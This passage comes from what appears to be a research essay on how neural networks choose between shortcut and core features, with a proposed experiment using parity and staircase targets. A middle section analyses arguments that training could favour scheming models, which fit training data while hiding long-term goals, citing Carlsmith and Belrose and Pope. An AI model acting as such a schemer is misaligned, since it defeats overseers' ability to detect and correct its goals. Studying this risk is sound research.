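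When both features were right 90% of the time, the networks relied more on the one with the larger scale. They also relied more on a less predictive shortcut if its scale was large enough, and one such network had a shortcut bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the core feature's scale, deeper networks were more biased toward it. Networks with linear units showed relatively little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

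Their theory even gives a rate of exchange between the two properties. For a very wide two-layer network with ReLU units (a common kind of nonlinear unit), they prove that the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product *aμ*. Here *a* is the feature's scale, and *μ* is its average distance from zero within each class, which grows with predictivity:

| Predictivity of the shortcut | *μ* | Scale needed to outweigh a core feature that is right 90% of the time |
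|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | more than 1 times the core's |
| 85% | 1.04 | more than 1.24 times |
| 60% | 0.25 | more than 5.1 times |

The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative. The proof is better evidence for the direction of the trade-off than for these exact rates.

Similar effects appear in images. Hermann and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 on pictures of a colored circle and a colored square. When the circle was four times as large, the network favored its color even when the square's color predicted the label better. They also trained the network on Waterbirds, where the bird predicted the label 99% of the time. Enlarging the bird, blanking out parts of the background or turning the background gray each improved accuracy on photographs where bird and background disagreed.

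None of these changes makes a rule longer or shorter. "Answer yes if the shortcut is positive" is the same rule at any scale, and "go to the dish" is the same rule when the agent's input contains six copies of the dish. But in the dish maze, the extra copies raised the dose needed to move the agent off the proxy. Hermann and colleagues did not measure threshold doses, and their core feature is sometimes wrong, so their results do not translate directly into counts of conflicting examples. Still, lowering the shortcut's predictivity is similar to raising the dose, and how far they had to lower it depended on the size of the signal.

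Availability can also include something closer to complexity. In another experiment, Hermann and colleagues passed the core feature through a series of random network layers, so that a classifier had to undo more steps to recover it. This also increased the shortcut bias. A threshold dose combines both kinds of availability in one number, so we can't tell from the dose alone how much each contributes.

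### Arguments that training selects simple goals

One argument about the risks of advanced AI is that training might favor *scheming*, in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later, because schemers' goals can be simpler. Carlsmith examines this argument in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of the report *Scheming AIs* (2023). Almost any long-term goal could give a model a reason to scheme, so training could produce a schemer with a very simple one, while a model that is meant to be honest and helpful needs a more specific goal.

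Carlsmith separates several meanings of "simple". A rule can be simple because a short program could express it, or because the network needs few parameters to represent it. People also call a hypothesis simple just because it has a high prior probability and so takes little evidence to establish. Carlsmith calls this last meaning "trivial simplicity", since it makes "simple hypotheses are more likely" true by definition.

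A threshold dose measures how much evidence it takes to establish the target over the proxy, which is simplicity only in a trivial sense. If a network needs few conflicting examples to switch, its bias toward the proxy was weak under those conditions. The dose doesn't show whether that bias arose because the proxy takes a shorter program or fewer parameters to compute. These experiments can therefore show that training favors some goals over others without showing that it favors simple ones.

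Carlsmith also argues that any advantage in simplicity is probably small. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty and reward whatever its goal is, so a simpler goal only reduces the number of bits needed to point to the right concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to point to any of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters in a model with a trillion.

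For the ideal learner, eight conflicting examples would outweigh a 50-bit advantage, but this doesn't show that eight examples would keep a real model from scheming. RoBERTa models with 100 million words of pretraining could already detect both an irregular verb and title case, yet the implied gap between the two was at least 200 bits. A network that already has a concept may therefore not switch to it as easily as Carlsmith's estimate suggests.

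More basically, a schemer may never meet a conflicting example. An agent that runs past the coin loses reward, so training can correct it. A successful schemer gives the answer that training rewards, because that serves its long-term goal. Its goal and the intended goal then both fit every training example, and *k* in the formula stays at zero however much data the designers add. Conflicting examples work against a proxy only if pursuing it changes the model's behavior during training.

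Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the simplicity argument. They argue that if "simple" means "has a short description in an efficient language", it means the same as "likely", and nobody can use intuitions about simplicity to work out what is likely. Their parody of the argument concludes that training should favor overfitting, because a network that overfits can do something very simple outside its training data, such as always giving the same answer. In practice, networks usually generalize. Belrose and Pope cite one that learned four-digit addition from 992 of the 100 million possible problems.

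Their reply fits well with the dose experiments, which also show that intuitions about simplicity are a poor guide to what a network learns. The parody is less convincing. A network that adds correctly on 992 problems and gives a constant answer on the rest has to store either those 992 answers or a rule for when to stop adding, so its complete description may be longer than a description of addition.

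In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader notes that a CoinRun agent trained with randomly placed coins in about 2% of levels learned to get the coin, even though an astronomical number of strange rules also fit those levels. This suggests that networks favor the simpler generalization. Another commenter doubts that the result is much evidence about scheming, which is far beyond what a CoinRun agent can do.

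The CoinRun result is good evidence that the rule a network learns is not a random pick from all the rules that fit the training data, although placing coins at random did not eliminate goal misgeneralization. The result does not show that complexity is the reason, because getting the coin may also be the easiest rule to learn from what the agent sees.

Carlsmith notes that if training selected strongly for simple goals, regardless of how the network reached them, models might end up with a very simple goal unrelated to training, such as maximizing hydrogen. Carlsmith is skeptical of this prediction. The dose experiments do not test it, because every proxy in them was chosen to predict the label or the reward during training. They therefore do not show how likely a network is to acquire a goal that training never made useful.

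### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The main requirement is a pair of targets where networks are faster to learn the one that takes more bits to specify. Parities and staircases would work. Each input could have 20 coordinates, and the proxy could be a single coordinate, which takes 4.3 bits to specify. One target would be a parity of six coordinates (15.2 bits), and the other a staircase of six (24.7 bits).

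For each target, the experimenter would add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on conflicting examples, half of them proxy-only and half target-only, and train perhaps 50 networks at each count. The result would be the count at which most networks reach a fixed accuracy on new conflicting inputs. The experimenter would then repeat this with a larger training set, longer training and a stronger proxy signal, changing one at a time.

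| Change | Ideal learner, 1% noise | List of exceptions | Fixed share of errors tolerated | Ease of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staircase instead of parity | rises from 2 to 4 | rises from 1 to 2 | stays the same | falls |
| 100 times as many ambiguous examples, same number of training steps | stays the same | stays the same or falls slightly | about 100 times as many | rises |
| Proxy coordinate multiplied by 8 | stays the same | stays the same | stays the same | rises |
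| Ten times as many training steps | stays the same | stays the same | falls if training tolerates fewer errors | falls |

Real networks would almost certainly need more than two or four examples, so the direction of each change matters more than the exact counts. The first row matters most. If the staircase needed more conflicting examples than the parity despite being faster to learn, that would be the first clear sign that the count reflects length in bits.

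The length of a rule depends on the language it is written in. A language with a short word for "staircase" and a long one for "parity" could reverse the order of the two families. But the choice of words adds the same number of bits at every degree, while the gap between the families grows from about 9 bits at degree 6 to 22 at degree 10. Repeating the experiment at several degrees would therefore show whether the counts follow the growing gap or only reflect the choice of language.
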